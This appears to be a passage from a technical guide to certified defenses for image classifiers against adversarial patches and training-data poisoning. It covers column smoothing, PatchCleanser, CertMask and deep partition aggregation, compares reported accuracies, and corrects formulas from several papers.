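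The votes also determine the largest patch the certificate covers, so finding it requires no retraining. A lead of L votes over a rival that loses ties protects against patches up to L/2 − s + 1 pixels wide, rounded down. With four-pixel strips, a lead of 20 covers a 7-by-7 patch. The largest possible lead is 32, so no CIFAR-10 certificate at this strip width can cover a patch more than 13 pixels wide.

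The formula for columns depends only on the patch's width. A patch 5 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image touches eight strips, the same number as a 5-by-5 patch. A line 25 pixels wide and one pixel high has the same area as that square but touches 28 strips, too many for any certificate. Rows or blocks are better suited to wide, flat patches.

### What the base classifier sees and how it votes

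Column smoothing uses the same "no value" marker for hidden pixels as randomized ablation. In a color image, each pixel is stored as six numbers (red, green, blue, and one minus each of these), and a hidden pixel is six zeros.

The proof works with any encoding that keeps the hidden pixels from influencing what the network receives, so a poor marker lowers accuracy without invalidating the certificate. The loss of accuracy is also small. When Levine and Feizi filled hidden pixels with the average color of the training set in their work on scattered pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.3% to 77.7% and the median certificate stayed at 7 pixels. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, reproduced the column smoothing results with hidden pixels set to zero.

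Any step that mixes neighboring pixels, such as resizing or blurring, has to come after everything outside the strip is hidden. Otherwise part of the patch leaks into strips assumed to be untouched in the proof, and the certificate is invalid. Salman and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels only after hiding the rest of the image.

For each strip, the base classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Levine and Feizi count a vote for every class whose score reaches a threshold θ, usually 0.3, rather than only for the class with the highest score. With that threshold, the classifier can vote for up to three classes on a strip, or for none if the strip contains no clear evidence. The proof still holds because, for each strip it touches, a patch can remove at most one vote from the top class and add at most one to any given rival.

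Abstention is especially useful for MNIST, where many strips near the edge of a digit are black. Without a threshold, all of these strips vote for whichever class the network predicts for a blank input. With strips two pixels wide, the threshold raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 19.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, where almost every strip contains part of the image's content, the gain was less than one percentage point.

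Evaluating all 32 strips takes 32 runs of the network, while randomized ablation takes 10,000 or more. Levine and Feizi measured about 0.006 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. The result is also exact, so the certificate avoids the 5% chance of error in randomized ablation.

Levine and Feizi also ran column smoothing with random sampling to measure the benefit of exact counting. With ordinary voting and the best width for each method, sampling certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images and exact counting certified 57.4%. They attribute part of the seven-point gain to removing estimation error, but that part must be small, because 10,000 samples estimate a class's share of the votes to within about one percentage point, while with only 32 strips the true share changes in steps of 3.1 points.

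The rest of the gain comes from comparing the top class with the runner-up instead of requiring a majority. With eight votes at risk, the majority test requires at least 25 of the 32 votes, but 23 were enough for cat in the example above. With abstentions, even 17 can be enough. If the other 15 strips abstain, the worst attack still leaves cat ahead of any rival by 9 to 8.

### The first patch certificate and the results of 2020

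Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) certified against patches a few months before Levine and Feizi did, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They first broke two defenses that filter suspicious regions out of an image. The better of the two defenses was 78% accurate against 42-by-42 patches when the attack ignored the filter, but only 14% accurate when the attack took the filter into account.

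Their own defense uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of a network can take. For a given patch position, every pixel under the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and every other pixel has its known value. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b, where a is under the patch and b is a visible pixel with value 0.5. Its output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for each class's final score. If the correct class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score, no patch in that position can change the answer. The verifier has to check every possible position, and a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 784.

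The ranges are valid but often much too wide, because the method treats each unit as independent of the others. If two units both output the same value a, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its ranges narrow. This limits what the network can learn and makes training slow. Checking every patch position during training would have taken almost 15 days for their large CIFAR-10 network, so they trained it on a few positions per image, chosen at random or by a second network that predicted the most dangerous ones. They still certified the trained network against all positions.

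The table compares this method with column smoothing, using the settings that gave each its highest certified accuracy.

| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds: certified (clean) | Column smoothing: certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | none | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Column smoothing nearly doubled certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and training took 2.5 hours on one graphics card instead of 15.4, but interval bounds did better on MNIST. The same pattern appears for attacks on scattered pixels. Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to these attacks and compared them with randomized ablation when the attacker changes ten pixels. Interval bounds certified 86.8% of MNIST digits, against 29.2% for ablation, but only 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images, against 45.0%. A small network with narrow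 ranges can classify digits, but photographs need a larger network, and the voting methods can use any network.

Chiang and colleagues considered their method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet", so Levine and Feizi had no earlier patch certificate to compare with on that dataset. Column smoothing's certified accuracy of 13.9% was about equal to the accuracy that the better of the two filtering defenses kept under Chiang and colleagues' attack. That filtering defense had a clean accuracy of 71%, however, and an ordinary network of the type that Levine and Feizi used reaches 76%. Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published Levine and Feizi's paper, were divided. One described the theorems as "simple counting arguments" with no technical contribution, and another considered the method impractical because of the lost accuracy on ImageNet. A proof by counting is an advantage for someone who has to implement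 a certificate, because it is easier to check for errors. Later defenses that use vision transformers or mask out suspicious regions certify far more images. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5% certified and 84.5% clean accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier. Its votes are all or nothing and provide no gradient, so the attack used the gradient of the base classifier's scores and checked after each step whether the actual vote had changed. It tried 80 random patch positions per image, with 150 steps at each. The classifier withstood these attacks much better than an unprotected network, and its accuracy never fell below the certified level.

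A further test used an L-infinity attack, which changes every pixel slightly. This attack reaches all 32 strips, so the certificate gives no guarantee against it. The column-smoothed classifier was somewhat less accurate under this attack than an ordinary network. A patch certificate is therefore not evidence of robustness in general.

### Getting more certificates from the same votes

The required lead of 2(m + s − 1) assumes that every vote the patch touches belongs to the top class. There may be no patch position where this is true. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, describe a tighter check. For each position, it leaves the untouched votes as they are, gives all the touched votes to the rival class and determines which class wins.

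Suppose cat has 23 votes and dog has 9. The lead of 14 fails the ordinary test, which requires 16. But suppose dog's votes are spread so evenly that any eight neighboring strips include at least two of them. A patch can then take at most six votes from cat, which keeps at least 17. Dog has at most seven untouched votes and gains the eight touched ones, for a total of at most 15. Cat wins wherever the patch is placed, so the image can be certified. This check doesn't require running the network again.

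*PatchGuard* (2020) combined this idea with a step that discards the most suspicious group of neighboring votes. Applied to column smoothing on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches from 56.2% to 57.7%. The gain nearly disappeared when Zhou, Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own trained networks, where column smoothing reached 57.1% and PatchGuard 57.2%. PatchGuard's discarding step also has to assume a patch size in advance, and Salman and colleagues point out that it certifies nothing against larger patches. With plain column smoothing, the certificate shrinks gradually as the patch grows.

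Combining classifiers improved clean accuracy more. Zhou, Wei and colleagues trained separate base classifiers for rows, columns and blocks, and took a majority vote among the three. Clean accuracy rose from 84.2% for column smoothing alone to 88.1%, and certified accuracy rose to 57.8%.

Some applications show the user several answers, such as a shopping app that suggests products matching a photograph. For these, a useful guarantee is that the correct answer stays among the top k. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, noticed that earlier methods checked each rival separately and so counted the attacker's votes more than once. In their example, panda has nine votes, cat four and dog four, and the patch can change three of panda's votes, leaving it with six. Either cat or dog could rise to seven, so the earlier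 methods guarantee only that panda stays in the top three. But for both to draw level with panda, each would need two more votes, and the attacker controls only three, so panda is certain to stay in the top two. On ImageNet, with a patch 96 pixels wide, their method certified up to 57.3% of images, while PatchGuard certified none.

### Choosing the shape, width and threshold

Columns are the best starting point. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 58.1% for columns and 56.1% for blocks, but blocks took about 28 times as long to evaluate. The similar accuracy is unsurprising, because columns and blocks show about as many pixels and a patch touches the same share of them. The best blocks were 12 pixels wide, so each shows 144 pixels, and a 5-by-5 patch touches 256 of the 1,024 blocks, or 25%. A four-pixel column shows 128 pixels, and the patch touches 8 of the 32 columns, also 25%.

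The gap was wider on MNIST, where columns certified 53.2% of digits, rows 45.3% and blocks 44.0%. This may be because a full-height slice of a digit is more distinctive than a small square. Showing two separate columns at once lowered the share certified to 39.2%, because a patch is more likely to touch at least one of them. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues searched systematically over block sizes and still found blocks up to five points worse than columns. Blocks are worth trying if the expected patches are wide and flat, or if the base classifier does badly on columns but well on squares of the same area.

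Column width has the largest effect. These are Levine and Feizi's results for 5-by-5 patches with θ = 0.3, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images they set aside for choosing settings.

| Column width | Lead needed, out of 32 votes | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 12 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 20 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
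| 11 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

If widening the columns raises both clean and certified accuracy, they were too narrow. If it raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy, they are now wider than the width that certifies the most images. A builder might still choose the wider setting, because going from 4 pixels to 8 gains 6.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 5.2 points of certified accuracy. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell faster, from 53.2% at a width of 2 to 33.0% at 4 and 21.5% at 6. The best width hardly changed with patch size, so one trained network can be used for a range of patch sizes.

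On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tried only one width, 25 pixels. Salman and colleagues later tested many widths on smaller images, where the equivalent width is 19 pixels. With the same type of network, they trained and tested with 37-pixel columns and raised certified accuracy from 18% to 27% against patches covering 2% of the image. Widening the columns only at test time raised it by less than one percentage point, so a network has to be retrained to get the full benefit of wider columns. Vision transformers depend much less on the training width, and *MRCert* (2026) still uses 19-pixel columns with them.

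The exact threshold matters less, as long as one is used. For four-pixel columns on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed between 56.6% and 58.1% for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4. On ImageNet it ranged from 12.0% to 14.5%, with the best result at 0.2. If the threshold is too high, the classifier abstains on strips that contain useful evidence. For MNIST blocks four pixels wide, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 cut certified accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3%. If the threshold is too low, a strip can count as a vote for wrong classes as well as the right one. This does the most harm with wide columns, which need a nearly unanimous vote. At a width of 11 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 41.2% with a threshold of 0.2 and 46.1% with 0.4.

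With MNIST blocks of three pixels or fewer, every threshold gave a clean accuracy of 9.8% and a certified accuracy of zero. This happens when every block abstains, because all classes then tie at zero votes and the tie rule returns class 0 for every image. Without a threshold, clean and certified accuracy were both 10.8%. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image produces this result, since no patch can change its answer. Clean and certified accuracy that are equal and close to chance therefore indicate that the classifier has learned nothing.

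Poor results can also come from training, because the base classifier memorizes the training set even though it sees a different part of each image every time. With 75 random pixels visible in each CIFAR-10 image, Levine and Feizi's base classifier was right on 99.3% of training images and 74.1% of test images. Salman and colleagues found the same problem with columns on ImageNet, so they started from a network already trained on whole images and stopped training early. At an equivalent column width, their method certified 18.3% of images against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 14.0% when *PatchGuard* tested the 2020 method. It therefore helps to track accuracy on partly hidden test images during training and keep the network from the point where that accuracy peaks.

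Large images take many runs of the network, one for each column position. Salman and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using only every tenth position, or more generally every t-th. A patch m pixels wide then touches about (m + s − 1)/t columns, rounded up, where s is the column width. The formula in their appendix mistakenly has t in place of s, although their reported accuracies are consistent with the correct version. For a 32-pixel patch, 37-pixel columns and every tenth position, the correct formula gives 7 and the printed one gives 5. Using the printed formula would certify images that are not safe.

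Even the correct formula can give a count that is one too low when t does not divide the image width. For example, if an image is 224 pixels wide and has 19-pixel columns starting at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, the formula gives 5 for a 32-pixel patch. But a patch at the left edge touches six columns, the ones starting at 0, 10, 20, 30, 210 and 220, because the last two wrap around. A short program that moves the patch through every position and counts the columns it touches avoids both errors.

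## Choosing a patch defense for large models and physical attacks

Column smoothing made patch certificates possible on ImageNet, but few builders would deploy a classifier with a clean accuracy of 44%. Some later defenses still classify small views of the image and limit how many views a patch can reach. Others mask the patch and classify the rest of the image with an ordinary network. Masking is now far more accurate on photographs, but its guarantee depends on a maximum patch size that the builder must set in advance.

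### Voting over small views

Column smoothing runs the network once for every strip. A network such as BagNet, whose internal features each depend on only a small square of the image, needs less computation because one run produces a whole grid of small views. The number of views that a patch can overlap is counted as for spaced columns, but both horizontally and vertically. With views 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch overlaps up to 6 in each direction, or 36 views out of several hundred.

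Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, limits how much evidence any one view can contribute, so a few corrupted views cannot easily outweigh the rest. *PatchGuard* applies its discarding step to the same kind of views. Both methods need only one run of the network. But each view shows only a fragment of the object, and clean accuracy on ImageNet was 49.5% for Clipped BagNet and about 55% for PatchGuard.

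Salman and colleagues kept the columns but changed the network to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer can use information from all the tokens to update each one. A convolutional network such as ResNet has to process the hidden part of the image too, but a transformer can drop the tokens that are completely hidden. A 224-by-224 image has 196 tokens, and a column 19 pixels wide touches only 28 or 42 of them. The network records each token's position before dropping any, so the column's location isn't lost.

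Replacing the ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.3% to 31.6% against patches covering 2% of the image, and made smoothing about 11 times as fast. A larger transformer, ViT-B, reached 38.3% certified accuracy and 69.3% clean accuracy. Widening its columns to 37 pixels at test time raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged. ViT-B is 81.8% accurate without a defense, so using small views still lowers its clean accuracy by about nine points.

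### Covering the patch with masks

A good network usually recognizes a photograph even when a blank square hides part of it, and *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this to defend against patches. If a mask hides the whole patch, the network receives only genuine pixels. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser uses a grid of masks, normally 6 by 6. The masks overlap enough that, wherever a patch of up to the assumed size lies, at least one of the 36 hides all of it.

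The attacker can influence the answer under every mask that leaves part of the patch visible, so the majority of the 36 answers may be wrong. A second round of masking determines which answer to trust.

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the majority answer and take each mask that gave a different one. Add every mask in the grid to it in turn, and classify each result.
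3. If all the two-mask answers match the answer under the first mask alone, return that answer. If any differs, discard it and try the next dissenting mask.
4. If no dissenting answer survives, return the majority answer.

Suppose the network labels a patched photograph of a dog "cat" under 33 masks, "dog" under two and "fox" under one. The mask that gave "fox" leaves part of the patch visible. When a second mask hides the patch, the network answers "dog", so PatchCleanser discards "fox". When the first mask already hides the patch, a second mask can only cover genuine pixels, and the network still answers "dog". PatchCleanser therefore returns "dog", despite the majority for "cat".

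To certify an image, the defender checks that the network gives the correct answer on the unattacked version under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, there are 666 such pairs. If the network passes this check, no patch of the assumed size can make any of the three exits return a wrong answer.

- Agreement in the first round: the mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer, so the masks cannot all agree on a wrong one.
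- A surviving dissenter: if its answer is wrong, one of the second masks hides the patch. What remains is the unattacked image under two masks, which the network classifies correctly, so the wrong answer doesn't survive.
- The majority: if the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is among the dissenters. All its two-mask answers are correct, so step 3 returns the correct answer before step 4 is reached.

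PatchCleanser's proof makes no assumption about the network, so a builder can use the most accurate one available. With a ViT-B that was 84.8% accurate on its own, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. It runs the network 36 times on an image if the predictions under all the masks agree, and up to 666 times if they differ. Using fewer masks saves time, but the masks must be larger. At its fastest setting, PatchCleanser took 79 milliseconds per image instead of 672, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

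Because the certificate requires correct answers under two masks, training the network on partly hidden images helps. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps PatchCleanser's procedure and improves only this training. *CertMask* reports that the resulting defense reaches 64.9% certified accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy.

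Many certified defenses need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network, according to Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023). Their method, *PatchCURE*, combines the two plans to reduce this. Its early layers process small views once. The two-round masking then works on the resulting features instead of the pixels, so only the later layers run repeatedly. The fastest version runs about as quickly as an undefended network and certifies over 18 percentage points more images than earlier defenses of similar speed.

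### CertMask and its missing step

CertMask, from November 2025, uses a single round of smaller masks. It places them so that a fixed number k of them hide any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions for all the masked images match, CertMask returns that class. If they differ and one class has exactly k votes, it returns that class, on the reasoning that these votes came from the k masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority class. Its reported certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch is the highest of the ImageNet results discussed here.

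*CertMask* proves that its masks cover every patch position k times, but not that the voting rule then finds the correct answer, and the rule can fail. Suppose there are 1,176 masks, and the six that hide the patch all give the correct answer, "dog". The attack succeeds if the patch makes the network answer "dog" under one more mask and "cat" under the other 1,169. "Dog" then has seven votes, no class has exactly six, and CertMask returns "cat". Correct answers on the unattacked image don't rule this out, because they don't limit what the network does when part of the patch is visible. PatchCleanser needs its second round for this reason.

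One round of masks does support a weaker guarantee, that the defense will detect an attack. If a patch changes the network's answer, the network still gives the original answer when a mask hides the patch, and the disagreement reveals the attack. An earlier defense called Minority Reports guarantees only this. When Xiang and colleagues ran it with PatchCleanser's masks, it certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, close to CertMask's 75.5%. Until someone proves the voting rule correct or repairs it, a builder should treat CertMask's figure as a detection rate, not a rate of guaranteed correct answers. Detection is useful where a person can take over, but an attacker can make such a system refuse to answer every time.

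CertMask's single round doesn't necessarily take less computation either. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But for a 32-pixel patch, CertMask's 48-pixel masks have to form a 42-by-28 grid, which means 1,176 runs per image.

### ImageNet results side by side

All the images in this comparison are 224 pixels wide, so a 2% patch is a 32-by-32-pixel square. The clean accuracy figures are for the 2% setting.

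| Defense | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Network runs per image | Milliseconds per image, alone / in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing (2020) | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 224 | 4,740 / 146 |
| Clipped BagNet (2020) | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 1 | 12 / 3 |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 1 | 44 / 3 |
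| Smoothed ViT-B (2021) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 224 partial | – / 31 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, every tenth column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 23 partial | – / 3 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B (2021) | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 36 to 666 | 672 / – |
| CertMask, ViT-B (2025), recovery unproven | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 1,176 at 2% | – |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | – | 39.5% | – | – | – |

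The two times in the last column come from different tests, so only times from the same test are comparable. Xiang and colleagues ran one image at a time, while Salman and colleagues ran batches of 1,024, which use a graphics card much more efficiently. The certified figures for every tenth column may be slightly too high because of the edge error described earlier.

PatchCleanser certifies more than four times as many images as column smoothing did in 2020, at nearly twice the clean accuracy. Part of the gain comes from better networks, but PatchCleanser also certified 53.0% of images with a ResNet. Results have improved little since then. The best figures with a complete proof of recovery date from 2021 to 2023, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label. PatchCleanser is the best starting point for a builder with enough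 computing power. If the classifier has to run nearly as fast as an undefended network, PatchCURE or a smoothed transformer with widely spaced columns is the better choice.

MRCert, from October 2026, certifies fewer images than PatchCleanser because its certificates also cover images that already contain a patch, which a deployed system may receive. PatchCleanser's certificates apply only to clean test images. To certify a possibly patched image this way without knowing its true label, the answer under every pair of masks would have to match the answer with no mask. If the patch has changed the answer, the mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so this check always fails. MRCert solves this problem by using up to four masks at once. On images where a real attack with 16-pixel patches had fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned and certified the correct answer for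 35.1%. PatchCURE certified none of them, although it often recovered the correct answer.

Voting defenses can already certify a patched image, since a large enough vote lead on that image also covers the version without the patch, but they certify fewer images this way. With a patch 32 pixels wide, MRCert guarantees a certificate both before and after an attack for 15.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 12.1% for the best voting method in the same test.

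### Setting the assumed patch size

Suppose a 70-centimeter traffic sign fills a 224-pixel image, and the builder expects stickers up to 10 centimeters wide. Such a sticker covers 32 pixels. For an image n pixels wide, an assumed patch width p and k masks in each direction, PatchCleanser's masks are s pixels apart and m pixels wide, where

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

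With six masks in each direction, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A 32-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, so the first mask still hides all of it.

Suppose the attacker's sticker is 3 millimeters wider and covers 33 pixels. If it starts at pixel 32, it ends at pixel 64. The first mask misses the patch's last column of pixels, and the second misses its first column. No mask hides the whole patch, so the proof fails. This happens at only about 4% of the possible positions, but the attacker can choose one of them. The classifier may still answer correctly, because the attacker can do little with a strip one pixel wide, but its certified accuracy against 33-pixel patches is zero.

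PatchGuard has the same weakness. In the example with views 17 pixels wide, a 33-pixel patch reaches seven views in each direction instead of six, so a discarding step designed for six doesn't remove them all. Salman and colleagues note that PatchGuard's three certified figures in the table come from separate models, each built for one patch size. In column smoothing, the extra pixel raises the required lead by only two votes out of 224.

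Assuming too large a patch does much less harm than assuming too small a one. If the builder assumes 64 pixels, or 20 centimeters, the masks become 90 pixels wide. Certified accuracy on ImageNet then falls from 62.1% to 46.1%, even if every real patch is only 32 pixels wide, while clean accuracy hardly changes. Assuming a patch that covers 3% of the image, about 39 pixels wide, lowers certified accuracy only to 59.0%. Some margin is necessary because a sticker exactly 32 pixels wide will usually be out of line with the pixel grid and affect 33 columns, and shrinking a camera image to 224 pixels can spread its edges further.

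Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the patch size. Their method estimates it from the image by starting with a very large mask and shrinking it until the network's predictions become inconsistent. They assume that any visible pixel of the patch can fool the network. An attacker could design a patch that violates this assumption so that the method underestimates its size, so a generous fixed size is safer.

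### Testing the assumptions against physical attacks

High certified accuracy on ImageNet doesn't automatically carry over to the traffic signs that motivate much of this work. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 43 classes of German signs. With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the image. A sign's class depends on a small symbol in the middle, which a single mask can hide. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when a mask covers the digits.

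Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images hidden by pairs of the defense's own masks, choosing masks near the center more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. When they attacked the signs, the defense without this training was slightly less accurate than no defense (74.6% against 76.6%), but with the training it reached 85.7%. All the patches were digital, so the test did not include printing, lighting or camera angle. A builder should measure certified accuracy on images from the intended application before relying on a figure from ImageNet.

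Most certificates also assume a single patch, but an attacker can use two. PatchCleanser can handle this by treating every pair of masks as one mask, but the model must then classify an image correctly under four masks at once for the image to be certified. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tests a defense against up to four patches. The defense replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, which suppresses small areas of unusual color, and then applies smoothing with a vision transformer. Under four 1% patches, its robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for a smoothed transformer without the filter. These accuracies were measured in tests and are not certified. The filter runs before the image is split into views and can use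 an attention map of the whole image, so a patch may affect views that it doesn't touch.

The test was also limited to attacks with patches in the corners of the image, which are an easy case for a defense that votes over columns. A 22-pixel patch reaches 40 of the 224 possible 19-pixel columns. Four patches in the corners reach only 62, because the upper and lower patches share columns and the columns wrap around from one side of the image to the other. Four patches spread across the width of the image could reach 160 columns, too many for any certificate. The reported clean accuracies also need caution, because for the smoothed transformer they fall from 77.8% to 63.3% as the number of patches rises from one to four, although clean images contain no patches.

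Physical patches are rarely square. PatchCleanser can handle any rectangular patch that occupies up to 1% of the image's pixels by using masks for six shapes, but this reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% in the 500-image test. The proof places no limit on what the patch looks like, so it still applies to a sticker that bends or creases if the deformed sticker fits inside one of the assumed rectangles.

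Size is a greater obstacle to certifying against patches on clothing. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, optimized patches with simulated fabric creases against four transformers trained to tell whether an image shows a person. The patches made the networks miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. But they covered 30% to 60% of the image, and some of the errors may have occurred because the patches hid so much of the person. A square covering 30% of a 224-pixel image is about 123 pixels wide. Column smoothing cannot certify against a patch wider than half the image, and PatchCleanser certified only 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch 112 pixels wide. These certificates therefore offer almost no protection against attacks like those Cools and colleagues tested.

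Finally, all these defenses protect classifiers, but many cameras rely on object detectors, which also have to locate each object. *PatchDEMUX* extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, but it doesn't locate the labeled objects. If a car first uses a detector to locate signs and then classifies each one, a patch that hides a sign from the detector keeps that sign from reaching the certified classifier. The detector needs its own defense, such as DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal designed in 2021 for attacks that hide objects.

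## Certifying against poisoned training data

The patch certificates assume that the attacker interferes only after the classifier is trained, but some attackers can tamper with the training data, an attack called poisoning. Spam filters, product recommenders and fake-review detectors are exposed to it because they learn from data that strangers supply. For example, a spammer who reports enough legitimate emails as junk can change what the filter learns.

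Poisoning can require very few examples. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, attacked a network that classifies photographs as dogs or fish. For more than 99% of the test photographs, they could change the classification by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a backdoor attack, which trains a network to respond to a trigger. They put a black square in the center of 32 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and relabeled those images as one chosen class. The trained network assigned 70% of test images with the same square to that class.

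### Counting the attacker's changes

Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of training samples the attacker inserts or removes. An inserted sample can look like anything and carry any label. Altering a sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers nine inserted images, nine removed images, or four altered images and one inserted image.

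An altered sample has to be counted twice because the original and the altered version may fall in different parts of the training set and so influence different votes. Other researchers count it once, so a builder has to check how alterations are counted before comparing certificates.

### Deep partition aggregation

Deep partition aggregation (DPA) lets each training sample influence only one vote.

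1. Choose a number of partitions k and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any sample into a whole number. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values.
2. Divide each sample's hash value by k and use the remainder as its partition number. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 26,137 goes into partition 37.
3. Train one base classifier on each partition, using nothing from the other partitions.
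4. To classify a new image, run all k base classifiers and return the most common answer. If two classes tie, return the lower-numbered one.
5. Certify half of the vote lead, rounded down.

If class c wins with n_c votes, the certificate is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The term 1[c′ < c] accounts for ties, as in column smoothing.

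For the proof, suppose the clean and poisoned training sets differ by at most ρ samples. Each of those samples has one hash value and so belongs to one partition, so at most ρ partitions differ. Every other partition contains the same samples as before and produces the same base classifier, which casts the same vote. At most ρ votes can therefore change, and since ρ is half the lead, the winning class stays the same.

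Suppose 50 base classifiers vote on a traffic sign, with 30 votes for "stop", 9 for "yield" and 11 spread over other signs. The lead is 21, so the certificate is 10. If ten changes in ten different partitions each move one vote from "stop" to "yield", "stop" still wins by 20 to 19. An eleventh could reverse that result. The certificate thus covers ten inserted or deleted training images, or five altered ones. With 50 partitions, no certificate can exceed 25, because a unanimous vote has a lead of 50.

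A builder usually has only a training set that may already be poisoned. The certificate is still useful because the proof holds whether the votes come from the clean set or the poisoned one. If the votes above came from a poisoned set and the attacker made at most ten changes, training on the clean set would also have produced the answer "stop".

The certificate is conservative because it assumes that one changed sample is enough to change a base classifier's vote, when many base classifiers are more stable. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flipped labels each base classifier can withstand, and obtain larger certificates when the partitions are few and large.

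### What the code has to get exactly right

The formula uses only the vote counts, so a program will report a certificate of 10 even if its training procedure does not meet the proof's conditions, and the accuracy figures will not show the mistake.

The hash must assign each sample to a partition based only on the sample itself. Suppose a program instead assigned samples by their position in the file, with the first going to partition 0, the second to partition 1, and so on. An attacker who inserted one image at the front would move all the existing images into the next partition. All 50 base classifiers would change, and the true guarantee would be zero. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) keeps the same condition when it extends DPA to networks of connected items, requiring that the value of one element not affect which partition another goes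 to.

An attacker who knows the hash can choose a partition for each poisoned image, for instance by brightening a few pixels until the sum of the pixel values has the right remainder. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which already assumes that each poisoned image falls in the partition where it does the most damage. Wang and Feizi report that the use of a pixel sum confused some researchers, who took it to mean that attackers can easily target a particular base classifier. Wang and Feizi multiply each pixel value by a random weight before adding, which makes the hash harder to manipulate.

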